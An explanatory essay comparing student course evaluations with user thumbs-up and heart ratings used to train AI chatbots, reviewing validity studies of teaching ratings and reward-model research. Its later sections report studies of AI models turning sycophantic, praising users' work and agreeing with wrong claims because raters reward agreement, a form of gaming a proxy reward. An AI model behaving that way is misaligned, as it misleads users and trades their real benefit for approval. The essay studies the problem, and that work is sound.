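# What student course evaluations teach about training AI on user ratings

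## How students rate courses and how users rate AI answers

A course evaluation is a form on which students rate a course or its teacher, usually in the weeks before the final exam. Universities have collected these ratings for decades and use them to help decide which teachers to keep, promote and pay more. A user rating is a person's reaction to an AI chatbot's answer, such as a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart. Chatbot companies collect these reactions as people use their products, and some, including Meta and OpenAI, have trained models on them.

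Course ratings and ratings of AI answers both stand in for outcomes that are harder to observe. A university wants its students to learn, and a company that wants a useful chatbot wants it to actually benefit users. These outcomes have to be measured separately from the ratings. Validity is the degree to which a rating tracks the outcome, while reliability is agreement between raters, or between one rater's marks at different times. *An evaluation of course evaluations* (Stark and Freishtat, 2014) explains the difference with bathroom scales. A hundred scales may all agree on your weight, but they don't measure your height. Researchers have long disputed how valid course evaluations are, and the same question now applies to the thumbs and hearts that users give AI answers.

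### How a course evaluation works

The routine is much the same across American universities. Students fill in the form anonymously during the last week or two of teaching. The Cal Poly Academic Senate's *Resolution on Student Perceptions of Learning Experience* (2026) reports on five other California campuses, where students had between six days and two weeks to respond, all before finals. All five released the results only after teachers had submitted their grades. Students therefore rate a course without knowing their final grade, though they often have a fair idea of it, and teachers cannot lower a class's grades in response to its evaluations.

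The item that counts most is usually an overall judgment. Since 1975, Berkeley students have rated the instructor's "overall teaching effectiveness" from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (extremely effective). In 2013, Cal Poly adopted two standard statements, one that the instructor was "educationally effective" and one that the course was. Other items are more specific. The University of New Mexico's *Summary of Student Evaluations of Teaching for Promotion and Tenure Review* includes five-point questions on how comfortable students feel approaching the instructor and how much they learned compared with other courses. The question about learning is still a rating, since it records what students believe they learned.

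Someone then converts the answers to numbers and averages them. Stark and Freishtat object that the numbers are only labels for ordered categories, and that nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 6 to 7. Two ratings of 5 have the same mean as a 3 and a 7, though the first class is content and the second is split. Missing answers can also make the mean misleading. At Cal Poly, the response rate has ranged from 66% in fall 2016 to 35% in spring 2020. Stark and Freishtat give an example in which half a class responds and all of them give a 2 out of 7. The mean for the whole class could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5, depending on how the other half would have rated it.

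Colleges use these averages to make many decisions about instructors. *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, a meta-analysis of studies comparing ratings with learning, lists hiring, firing, promotion, tenure, merit pay and teaching awards. Linse (2017) adds annual and post-tenure reviews. In surveys of deans published by the American Association of University Professors, the share of colleges that always used student ratings to judge teaching rose from 88.1% in 2000 to 94.2% in 2010.

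In promotion files, some universities compare a candidate's student ratings with those for other courses. Under the New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Course Evaluation Report Procedures for Promotion & Tenure*, staff take each candidate's score on one item, "Overall teaching effectiveness of the instructor", from up to ten years of courses and list it beside the averages for the department, college and university. The University of South Carolina's *Teaching Summary* has a similar table, with a column for the spread among comparable courses.

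NJIT's staff advise committees to read the average rating alongside other evidence, and South Carolina also requires reviews by colleagues. But of the twelve US institutions in *Current Sources of Evidence* (2025), a snapshot hosted by SERC at Carleton College, ten gave faculty and administrators no guidance on interpreting the ratings. The twelve rarely required peer observations in a promotion file. When a file contains little else about teaching, an average given to one decimal place will influence the decision whatever the instructions are. According to the American Sociological Association's *Statement on Student Evaluations of Teaching* (2019), a small difference in averages can decide whether a teacher on a short contract keeps the job.

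### How a user rating becomes a training signal

A chatbot company can read its user ratings, as a department chair reads course evaluations, and it can also train its model on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines this training, which is called reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and engineers update the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of the reward signals.

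Users are not present during this training, so engineers train a reward model to predict how highly users would rate an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that a team at Meta built from heart reactions, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to an answer by pressing and holding it. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from.

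The reward model gives each answer a score *u*, which a standard function σ turns into a probability between 0 and 1. With *s* for the label, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −[*s* · log σ(*u*) + (1 − *s*) · log(1 − σ(*u*))]

When the answer got a heart, only the first term remains, and the loss is small if the predicted probability of a heart was high. Without a heart, only the second term remains, and the loss is small if that probability was low. Because hearts are a hundred times as common in the training data as in real use, the raw probabilities will be too high. This hardly matters for training the chatbot, which depends on which answers score higher than others.

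In the last step, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training software updated the chatbot toward the best of the four. Han and colleagues used this reward model alongside two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and added a penalty for drifting far from the original chatbot. At this stage the chatbot is trained on predicted hearts, so if the reward model mispredicts what users like, the chatbot will learn the same mistake.

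Han and colleagues labeled an answer without a heart as 0, but a user may leave no heart because they disliked the answer, thought it was fine and moved on, or never react to anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) formalizes this problem using the example of a user who copies an answer. The user copies the answer only if they like it (*Y\** = 1) and also act on it (*T* = 1). The company wants to know *Y\** but sees only the product of *Y\** and *T*.

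Suppose 80% of users like a plain answer and 50% like a warmer one, but only one in 500 of those who like the plain answer reacts, compared with one in 200 of those who like the warmer one. If each answer is shown to 10,000 users, the plain one gets 16 reactions and the warmer one gets 25. A reward model fitted to those counts will score the warmer answer higher, even though fewer users liked it.

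Paid annotators give a different kind of signal. They usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, following written guidelines. The reward model then learns from the difference between two scores:

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Because the same person judges both answers, their tendency to mark high or low, called rater generosity, cancels out. The annotator also has to choose, so there are no missing ratings to interpret. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe building chat models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For similar reasons, they used annotators' choices as their main reward. They found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and gave them a supporting role.

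Han and colleagues argue for using ratings from users because annotators apply a definition of quality that researchers wrote, and may not share the goals of the person who asked the question. This is a fair point, and universities ask students as well as other teachers for the same reason. But it concerns whose preferences the company learns. An annotator who prefers an answer and a user who hearts it can both be mistaken about whether it helped.

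### The two side by side

| | Course evaluation | User rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | A student in the course | A user of the chatbot |
| Thing rated | A whole course or its teacher | One answer |
| Reward to the rated party | Reappointment, promotion, tenure, higher pay | Training that makes similar answers more likely |
| Outcome | What the student learned | The user's real benefit |
| When the outcome shows | In later courses or at work, months or years on | At once for some tasks, much later or never for others |

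Students and users mostly give immediate ratings, before seeing whether the course or answer helped. A delayed rating comes afterward, for example from a graduate looking back on a course or a user who has followed the AI's advice.

A course rating covers a whole term, so a teacher who gets a 4.2 can't tell from it what went wrong. Users give a heart to a single answer, which makes it far easier to learn from. But Han and colleagues observed that users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the last message may get credit for earlier ones. Effects that build up slowly over many conversations, such as a habit of relying on the chatbot, also can't be traced to a single answer.

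Teachers also control the grades of the students who rate them, and can be lenient, giving higher grades than other teachers would for the same work. Under South Carolina's form, the department should note when a low rating may come from stricter grading. A chatbot can't give grades, but besides a better answer it can offer praise, agreement or reassurance. Offering more of these than the facts warrant is called sycophancy. The evidence on grades and ratings applies to chatbots only by analogy, because a student has a practical reason to want an A, whereas flattery works, if it does, because people enjoy it or fail to notice it.

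Companies can run experiments much more easily than universities can. Han and colleagues assigned users at random to one of three versions of the chatbot and collected at least a million prompts for each. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic and read the results after a week. Universities rarely assign students to teachers at random, so a popular teacher's good results may only reflect which students signed up. Stark and Freishtat name two places where researchers could use random assignment, the US Air Force Academy and Bocconi University in Milan. Researchers there could follow students into later courses to estimate a teacher's value added, meaning the teacher's effect on later results after allowing for differences between students.

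The companies' advantage is limited because their randomized experiments compare versions only on the outcomes they measure. The experiments reliably show which version earns more hearts or longer chats, but to learn which version leaves users better off, a company would have to measure that too.

The other large difference is optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a system is selected or trained to raise a score. A teacher with three courses a term collects 60 averages in ten years, and has plenty of reasons besides ratings to teach in a certain way. Han and colleagues' training took about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. If each example was one prompt with four candidate answers, about five million answers were written and scored for hearts, helpfulness or safety in a day or two. This kind of search can easily find weaknesses in the rating that a teacher might never notice, or might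 be ashamed to use. The limits on the chatbot are whatever the engineers put in, here the two other reward models and the penalty on drift.

### Where the comparison weakens

Sometimes the user can see right away whether an answer is good. A programmer runs the suggested code and the test passes, or a writer asks for a shorter sentence and gets one. Because the user learns the outcome at about the time of rating, the doubts about course evaluations apply much less. Students can also judge some parts of a course directly. Stark and Freishtat think students are well placed to report whether they could hear the lecturer or read the handwriting, but poorly placed to rate teaching effectiveness.

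A rating's value depends on how much the rater can observe, which is easy to overestimate. Users who ask a question because they don't know the answer are not well equipped to judge whether the response is correct. In Han and colleagues' data, users often gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

Enjoyment can also be the aim. Nie and colleagues describe their characters as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, and contrast them with assistants whose work can be checked objectively. If someone chats with a pirate character for fun and has fun, a heart measures the outcome almost directly. It is a weaker measure of well-being, which may depend on what the chatting replaces. Their behavioral signals are less direct still. One records only whether the user wrote back within ten minutes,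 and people also write back when they are annoyed.

User ratings of AI answers most resemble course evaluations when a person relies on an answer now and finds out later whether it was right. OpenAI's staff wrote in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can rate the reply within seconds but will need months to learn whether the advice was good.

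## Checking ratings against a measured outcome

To find out whether a rating is valid, someone has to measure the outcome separately and compare it with the rating. Researchers have compared course evaluations with final exams, grades in later courses and earnings after college. Ratings seem to predict final exam scores fairly well in the older studies, but they are much worse at predicting later outcomes.

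### One course, many teachers, one exam

The classic test uses a large course taught in many sections, each with its own teacher. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) describes the ideal version of this multisection study. All sections follow the same outline, and the university assigns students to them at random. Students rate their teachers, then all take the same final exam. The researcher averages the ratings and the exam scores within each section and correlates the two averages across sections. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, sections with higher ratings should also have higher exam scores.

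The averaging matters because the question is about teachers. Within one section, a student who is doing well may rate the teacher higher than a struggling classmate does. Using section averages mostly removes this difference, which a correlation across individual students would pick up.

Random assignment matters because students don't sort themselves evenly across sections. Suppose keen students hear that a teacher is good and sign up early, while the 8 a.m. section fills with people who registered late. The keen students will probably score higher on the exam, and they may also give higher ratings, since interested students tend to enjoy a course more. Ratings and scores would then rise together even if both teachers taught equally well. Random assignment makes the sections similar on average in ability, interest and other traits, including ones nobody measured.

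Few universities assign students this way, so many researchers adjust the scores instead. They predict each student's exam score from earlier results, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and average the differences by section. This accounts for differences between students that show up in their earlier results, but the records usually don't include a student's reasons for choosing a teacher.

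### Cohen's averages and the small studies behind them

In 1981 Peter Cohen combined the results of 68 multisection courses. On average, exam scores had a correlation of .43 with overall instructor ratings and .47 with overall course ratings. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation two measures share, so instructor ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in exam scores between sections. Cohen took this as strong support for the ratings, and reviewers and teaching handbooks repeated his conclusion for decades.

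Uttl and colleagues re-examined the individual studies and found that many were very small. Two of them, both published by Bendig in 1953, each covered five sections of an introductory psychology course. The correlation was .90 in one and −.80 in the other. With so few sections, one unusual class can greatly change the correlation.

Small studies also distort the average if journals prefer statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce. By the usual standard, a correlation must be at least .88 to count as significant in a study with five sections, .44 with 20 sections, and .22 with 80. Small studies are therefore likely to be published only if they find a very large correlation. If the true correlation is small and positive, more of these very large correlations will be positive than negative, and the published average will be too high.

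The figures fit this account. Among the larger studies, Benton and Scott (1976) found a correlation of .17 across 31 English sections, and Beleche and colleagues (2012) found .21 across 82 sections. Clayson's 2009 meta-analysis gave an average of .33 when studies were weighted equally, but .13 when they were weighted by number of sections. When Uttl and colleagues adjusted Cohen's own data for the effect of small studies, the correlation fell from .43 to .27. They then combined all the multisection studies they could find and reported no significant correlation between ratings and learning. They suggest that institutions focused on student learning may want to stop using ratings to measure teaching effectiveness.

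The adjusted correlation of .27 is still positive and corresponds to about 7% of the variation between sections. A result that isn't significant also doesn't prove that the true correlation is zero. The reanalysis is most convincing as a reason to distrust Cohen's .43, because the choice of studies made such a difference. Dowell and Neal (1982) and Cohen (1983) used the same criteria to look for studies that controlled for students' earlier ability, but Dowell and Neal found five and Cohen found 40.

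Defenders of the ratings have relied heavily on the multisection studies. Marsh (2007) thought they supported the ratings perhaps more than any other research did. Benton and Cashin (2012) stressed that classes with higher-rated instructors tended to score higher on the external exam. Both wrote before the 2017 reanalysis and so could not respond to it, but part of their case still holds. Random error in ratings and exams weakens the observed correlation between them, so the true one may be somewhat stronger. A final exam also covers only some of what a course is meant to achieve. Davis (2009) adds that students of highly rated teachers are more inclined to continue in the subject, which an exam would not measure.

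That is a reasonable case for treating ratings as weak evidence about teaching, but not for using them to choose between two teachers whose averages differ by a few tenths of a point.

### How to estimate a teacher's later effect

An exam at the end of a course measures what students can do that week. A university presumably also wants them to remember the material and be able to use it. To test ratings against later results, researchers need to estimate each teacher's value added. Warnick, Light and Yim (2025), in *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education*, use an equation that, with the subscripts left out, looks like this:

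*A* = *Xβ* + *Cγ* + *ρ* + *λ* + *μ* + *ε*

*A* is a student's later result, such as their grade point average (GPA) in the next semester. The next four terms represent things the teacher didn't cause: the student's background (*X*), their classmates (*C*), the course (*ρ*) and the academic term (*λ*). The coefficients *β* and *γ* are the weights on background and classmates, estimated from the data. *μ* is the teacher's value added, and *ε* is everything else that affected the student's result.

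The researchers use the first four terms to predict each student's result and subtract the prediction from the actual result. The difference is *μ* plus *ε*. They average this difference over all of a teacher's students, which mostly cancels the individual luck in *ε* and leaves an estimate of *μ*. If a teacher's value added is 0.13, their students' next-semester GPA is 0.13 points higher than that of similar students who took the same course with an average teacher.

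Luck cancels less well when a teacher has had few students, so researchers shrink each estimate toward the average. In simplified form, the share of the raw estimate they keep is

*V* / (*V* + *S*/*n*)

where *V* is the variance of value added among teachers, *S* is the variance of *ε* among students, and *n* is the number of students. In the Texas data that Warnick and colleagues analyze, *V* is about 0.018 for next-semester GPA. If *S* were 0.64, a teacher with 30 students would keep 46% of the raw estimate, and one with 300 would keep 89%. Without this step, the top and bottom of any ranking would fill up with teachers who had taught very few people.

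All of this works only if *ε* is unrelated to which teacher a student had. If ambitious students choose certain teachers, their ambition will look like good teaching.

### The Air Force Academy and Bocconi

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records on 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar assigned students at random to sections of required courses. All introductory calculus teachers used the same syllabus and exams. They divided the grading by question, with one teacher marking question 1 for every student and another marking question 2, so a teacher could not raise a class's scores by grading leniently.

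The Academy also required students to take nine further courses that build on calculus, including physics, statistics and aeronautics. At most universities, a student whose calculus teacher put them off the subject would stop taking math and drop out of the data. Academy students still had to take the later courses, even if they majored in the humanities.

Carrell and West estimated each calculus teacher's value added to students' results in calculus and in later courses. They then ranked the teachers on both measures and compared the rankings with average ratings of how effectively the teacher had helped students learn. The correlation between ratings and value added was 0.36 for calculus and −0.31 for later courses. All six rating questions that they report followed this pattern, including the one about how much students had learned. The teacher with the lowest value added in later courses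 ranked sixth in the ratings.

The 0.36 is close to Cohen's .43. Someone who looked only at the calculus exam would have concluded that the Academy's ratings were reasonably valid, and might have promoted the teachers whose students later did worse.

Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Every teacher saw the calculus exam in advance and could drill students on it. Teachers with more than three years' experience had lower value added in calculus and higher value added afterward, which would make sense if newer teachers kept closely to the exam while experienced ones taught more broadly. But students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder later to raise their grades. In that case, some of their later success would come from their own effort, and the low ratings would be less unfair than they look.

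The −0.31 also makes the negative sign look more certain than it is. Carrell and West's direct estimate of how the two kinds of value added move together was slightly negative but not statistically different from zero. The link with ratings is somewhat firmer, since ratings on all six questions were negatively related to later results, three significantly at the 5% level and three only at the 10% level. The ratings cover calculus teachers at a single military academy.

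A study at Bocconi University in Milan makes it harder to attribute the result to military life. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), as summarized in Morrill's *Degrading the Grade* (2026), found that teachers who gave higher grades got better ratings and that more effective teachers got worse ones.

### Grades and earnings in Texas

Warnick and colleagues wanted a method that would work at ordinary universities, where students choose their teachers. One student may take organic chemistry to prepare for medical school and another to become a chemist, and they may pick different teachers for that reason. Because students' earlier courses hint at their plans, the researchers grouped students who had taken similar courses, then compared students in the same group who took the same course with different teachers.

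Warnick and colleagues tested this at Purdue University, which for a time assigned students to courses at random after they had submitted their preferences. The new method ranked teachers in much the same order as estimates based on the random assignment, with a correlation of 0.83. They also checked whether value added predicted later students' results. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the predictions were right on average. The new method's coefficients were between 0.70 and 0.90, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the usual adjustment for earlier grades and test scores. This casts doubt on the many multisection studies that relied on a similar adjustment in place of random assignment.

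The team then applied the method to 33 public universities in Texas. A teacher one standard deviation above average, better than about five in six colleagues, raised students' next-semester GPA by 0.13 points and their earnings six years after starting college by 17%. So teachers differ in ways that matter, and a valid rating would reflect those differences.

For one of the universities, Texas Tech, the researchers collected course evaluations from 2006 to 2023. In their May 2025 draft, a teaching score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.10 standard deviations more value added to next-semester GPA. For value added to earnings, the figure was −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. For leniency, which the researchers measured as the gap between a teacher's average grades and those of others teaching the same subject at the same level, it was 0.16. This measure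 doesn't account for differences between students, so some teachers who look lenient may have had stronger classes. Morrill cites an April 2026 version in which ratings are about three times as strongly correlated with leniency as with value added. In the 2025 draft, the ratio was between one and a half and two.

The weak link matters because Texas Tech seems to act on the ratings. Among instructors on short-term contracts, those rated one standard deviation higher were 4 percentage points more likely to be teaching there the next year. Value added did not significantly predict who stayed. Warnick and colleagues estimate that the average student would earn about 2.7% more if decisions about these instructors depended on value added to earnings the way they now depend on ratings.

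### Why Texas and the Academy disagree

Ratings had a weak positive relationship with later grades in Texas and a negative one at the Academy. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Air Force Academy | Texas Tech |
|---|---|---|
| How students got their teachers | Random assignment | Their own choice, with a statistical adjustment |
| Courses with ratings | Introductory calculus | Courses across the university |
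| Calculus or course exam | Shared by all sections, seen by teachers in advance | No common exam in the analysis |
| Later result | Scores in required courses that build on calculus | GPA in the next semester, whatever the courses |
| Ratings and later result | −0.31 | 0.10 |

The most important difference is probably in the later result measured. A cadet who never understood calculus will struggle in aeronautics and can't avoid taking it. But a Texas student who learned little in one course can take something unrelated or easier next semester, and their GPA may not suffer. Warnick and colleagues point out that teachers may affect GPA by changing which courses students take later. GPA also depends on how generously later teachers grade.

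The Academy's shared exam may matter too, because drilling for a known exam could please students and raise their scores while teaching them less of what they needed later. Teachers who write their own exams have less reason to drill, so pleasing students now may conflict less with preparing them for later.

Some of the positive estimate could also come from students choosing their teachers. Adjusting for course histories corrects for this well but not perfectly, so if motivated students seek out highly rated teachers, those teachers will look a little better than they are. More than one of these explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the two studies how much each contributes. For a university deciding whom to promote, the disagreement matters less than it might seem, because even the favorable estimate is very small.

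### The same test for AI answers

A company can test its user ratings in the same way. It randomly assigns users to different versions of a chatbot, collects ratings as usual, separately measures how well the users did, and checks whether the version with higher ratings was also more useful. Companies already run the randomized comparisons, so they usually need to add only the outcome measurement.

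That outcome can't be another sign of approval. Han and colleagues at Meta, for example, checked hearts against whether users came back, which doesn't show whether coming back did them any good. For code, the company could run tests the user hasn't seen. For factual questions it could check the answers, and for advice it could ask users months later what happened.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment that comes close to this design. The researchers recruited 297 American workers online and asked each to write two business documents with an AI assistant, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on introducing hybrid work. Everyone used GPT-5.3 in a chat window beside an editable document. For the first document, a randomly chosen group of 153 also had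 planning panels. The panels displayed questions about the document's intended reader and purpose, then suggested ways to break the task into parts before the assistant wrote a draft.

Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the documents from 1 to 4 on each of seven qualities, such as argument and feasibility. The researchers first removed the formatting, because documents from the planning group had more headings and headings affected the scores. Documents written with the panels scored 0.089 points higher, or 0.29 standard deviations. But people who used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a scale from 1 to 5.

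Neither group had the panels for the second document, but those who had used them earlier still scored 0.070 points higher. The second document served the same purpose as the follow-on course in Carrell and West's study, over a much shorter period. Three days later, 65% of the planning group could recall the topic of their first document, compared with 46% of the others, though only about half the participants answered the follow-up survey.

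The AI model's scores agreed only moderately with people's. But human raters who scored a sample of 107 documents also favored the planning group, by 0.44 points, a much larger margin than the AI model's. They saw the documents with formatting, so the extra headings may have impressed them. Both methods put the planning group ahead, and a flaw in either seems unlikely to explain why that group also gave lower ratings.

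The users may have had good reason for their ratings. The panels added more than 11 minutes to a task that took the other group 16 minutes, and people who used them reported feeling more stressed and rushed. Someone who needs an adequate document quickly may sensibly prefer the faster tool. Participants also used only one version for their first document, so they couldn't tell that the panels had improved it. Their ratings may have accurately reflected how the work felt but were still a poor guide to the quality of the document. A company that chose between the two designs by helpfulness ratings would have dropped the panels and lost the improvement in quality.

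The experiment changed the interface around the model, and the rating came from a survey question at the end of the task. The results could differ for a thumbs-up on a single answer.

Sometimes the outcome barely differs between versions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared feedback on people's writing from four AI personas, ranging from strongly sycophantic to objective. Drafts improved by 0.24 points on a five-point scale with the most sycophantic persona and by 0.34 with the objective one. The final drafts did not differ significantly after adjustment for the quality of the first draft and the writing task. If users preferred one of those personas, that would not be evidence that it had improved their writing more.

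### Avoiding the mistakes of the education studies

The choice of outcome can reverse the conclusion about whether AI ratings are valid, as it did for calculus. Kewenig and colleagues cite large field studies in which AI help tended to improve the work students did with it, such as homework, but lower their performance in closed-book exams. A company might therefore find its ratings valid when it checks them against homework and invalid when it checks them against exams. The company should measure the finished document if that is mainly what users want, and what users can do later without the AI if they are trying to learn.

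The company also has to compare versions of the chatbot, for the same reason that education researchers compare sections of a course. Within each version, users who did well may give higher ratings, but the version with the higher average rating could still have worse results. A correlation across individual users therefore doesn't show whether changing the chatbot through training will help.

A single comparison between two versions shows only whether ratings and results agreed that time. To estimate how valid its ratings are in general, a company needs to compare many versions. With only five, as in Bendig's 1953 work, the correlation could easily come out at .90 or −.80. Millions of users would make each version's average more precise, but there would still be only five averages to compare. The company should also keep the results of every comparison, including the unremarkable ones. If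 its staff remember only the launches where ratings and results rose together, they will overestimate the ratings' validity, as readers of the published multisection studies did.

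## Finding out what else raters reward

When ratings track the outcome only weakly, other things must also affect them, including chance. Raters may also reward an easy grade or an entertaining lecture. Anything that raises ratings without an equal gain in the outcome is a bias.

A factor can shift ratings without biasing them. Marsh and Roche give the example of class size in *Making Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness Effective* (1997). Students in small classes give higher ratings for group interaction and rapport, but not for most other aspects of teaching. Teachers' ratings of themselves follow the same pattern. Discussion probably does go better in a small class, so the students are reporting a real difference.

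### Leniency

Classes with higher grades tend to give higher ratings. Marsh and Roche, who defend course evaluations, put the correlation at about .20. The statistician Valen Johnson, who thinks grades seriously bias ratings, found a similar average of .21 across some three dozen studies, according to a review of his book by Esty (2004).

Researchers disagree about why students who get higher grades also rate their teachers more highly. The students may have learned more, in which case both the grades and the ratings are deserved. They may be rewarding a generous grader. Or they may have already been keen on the subject, and so both earned higher grades and enjoyed the course more.

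A change of policy at Wellesley College, a women's college near Boston, helps to separate these explanations. From fall 2004, the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students was supposed to be no higher than 3.33, a B+. The sciences and economics mostly graded below that already, but most other departments had to lower their grades. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared the two groups of departments between 1998 and 2008:

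effect of the cap = (change in ratings where grades had to fall) − (change in ratings elsewhere)

The subtraction removes lasting differences between departments, along with anything that affected the whole college equally.

Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the others, mainly because teachers gave fewer As. Teachers' average rating fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale. The share of students who would not recommend their teacher rose from about 5% to just over 7%. Nearly every student filled in the form, because those who didn't had to wait longer to see their grades, so the drop can't have come from unhappy students becoming more likely to respond.

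Learning can't easily explain this, because students in English and Spanish would have had to start learning less just as their grades fell, while students in chemistry did not. The keen-student explanation is hardly more plausible. Enrollment in the affected courses dropped by nearly a fifth, so the mix of students could have changed, but Butcher and colleagues found no shift in students' initial test scores. They had no measure of interest in the subject, but if the students who left cared more about grades than about the subject, the ratings should have gone up.

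The remaining explanations are the lower grades themselves and students' resentment of the new rule. Resentment might fade after a few years, while a strict teacher at a college without a cap could keep getting low ratings. Wellesley ended the cap in fall 2019 (Shennan, 2019, *Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy*), so researchers could check whether ratings in those departments recovered. *The impact of grade ceilings on student grades and course evaluations* (Gorry, 2017) offers some support from elsewhere, finding that a ceiling of 2.8 on average grades significantly lowered course evaluations.

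Johnson's own data suggest why grades might matter. *The DUET Experiment*, a chapter of his 2003 book, describes a website where 1,894 Duke University students completed 11,521 course evaluations in 1998–99. First-year students rated their fall courses twice, about ten weeks into the semester and again in the spring, when they knew their final grades. Most of the teaching was over by the first rating, so if a student's opinion later changed in line with the final grade, the grade is a more likely cause than the teaching.

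Johnson told ScienceBlog's *Adjusting GPAs* that both expected and received grades had a powerful effect on ratings, and that students getting a C were very unlikely to rate the teacher highly. But the data gave little support to the idea that students were rewarding generous graders. Esty reports that a student's own grade predicted their ratings much better than the class average did, which Johnson also took as evidence against the learning explanation. He preferred the explanation that students credit themselves for good grades and blame someone else for bad ones. Only 29% of eligible students took part, and server failures discouraged some students, so the participants may not have been typical.

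Raising everyone's grades improves a teacher's ratings whether students are grateful for an A or resentful of a C, so the teacher's incentive is much the same.

Lin's *A Closer Look at the Relationship between Grades and Teacher Evaluation* compared students who had taken a midterm with students who had not. Grades were significantly related to ratings only in the midterm group. If students were simply rating how much they had learned, the link should have appeared in both groups, although students without a midterm also had less evidence of their learning.

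### Marsh and Roche's case against a large leniency effect

Marsh and Roche accept that leniency may bias ratings but think the effect is small. They harshly criticize the early experiments, in which researchers misled students about their grades, sometimes by a whole letter, just before collecting ratings. Even then, most of the differences were not significant. In one experiment, only 2 of 10 questions showed a significant effect.

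They take a laboratory study by Abrami and colleagues (1980) more seriously. Students watched a recorded lecture, rated it and took a test. Two weeks later they received grades based on their actual results, but on different scales, so that an average performance earned a B in one group, a C+ in another and a C in a third. They then watched and rated a similar lecture. The grading scale had only weak and inconsistent effects on the ratings.

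Marsh and Roche also estimate that students' earlier interest in the subject explains about a third of the link between expected grades and ratings. In *Effects of Grading Leniency and Low Workload on Students' Evaluations of Teaching* (2000), they report that grades correlated most strongly with ratings of learning, at .30, and were unrelated to some other ratings, such as organization and enthusiasm. Students who were grateful for high grades would presumably have given higher ratings on every question.

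That pattern is good evidence against the idea that students raise all their ratings to thank teachers for high grades. It is weaker evidence that the students had learned more, because the learning question measures only how much they think they learned, and getting an A may convince them that they learned a lot. Marsh and Roche's other main evidence was the multisection studies, which looked stronger in 1997 than they have since the 2017 reanalysis.

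The Wellesley study also avoids most of their objections to the early experiments, because the grades were real, the change was modest and nobody deceived the students. Lenient grading therefore probably raises ratings, though it may not explain the whole correlation of .20.

### Agreement and praise from a chatbot

A chatbot's closest equivalents to lenient grading are agreeing with the user's opinion and judging the user's work generously. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that they gave more positive feedback on an argument, poem or math solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

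To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to the workers' choices:

probability that A is preferred to B = σ(*α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + … + *α*₂₃*φ*₂₃)

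For each feature, *φ* is 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight *α* is how much that feature counts, and σ again turns a score into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the workers chose. The workers were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

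This analysis has the same weakness as the correlation between grades and ratings. Users are often right, and an answer that agrees with a correct statement deserves a better rating. To address this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI model to assess both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 test answers, the model's classifications of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

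They applied this method to HH-RLHF and two other collections. Chatbot Arena records votes by members of the public, who compare answers from two models. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
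|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Impossible to verify, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, about a moral or personal matter | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was therefore reasonable. The worrying figure is the 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where voters favored agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Of the three groups, these voters are the most like people who tap thumbs-up in a chatbot, because they are ordinary users choosing the answer they like. But the two answers they compared usually came from different models and would have differed in many ways besides agreement.

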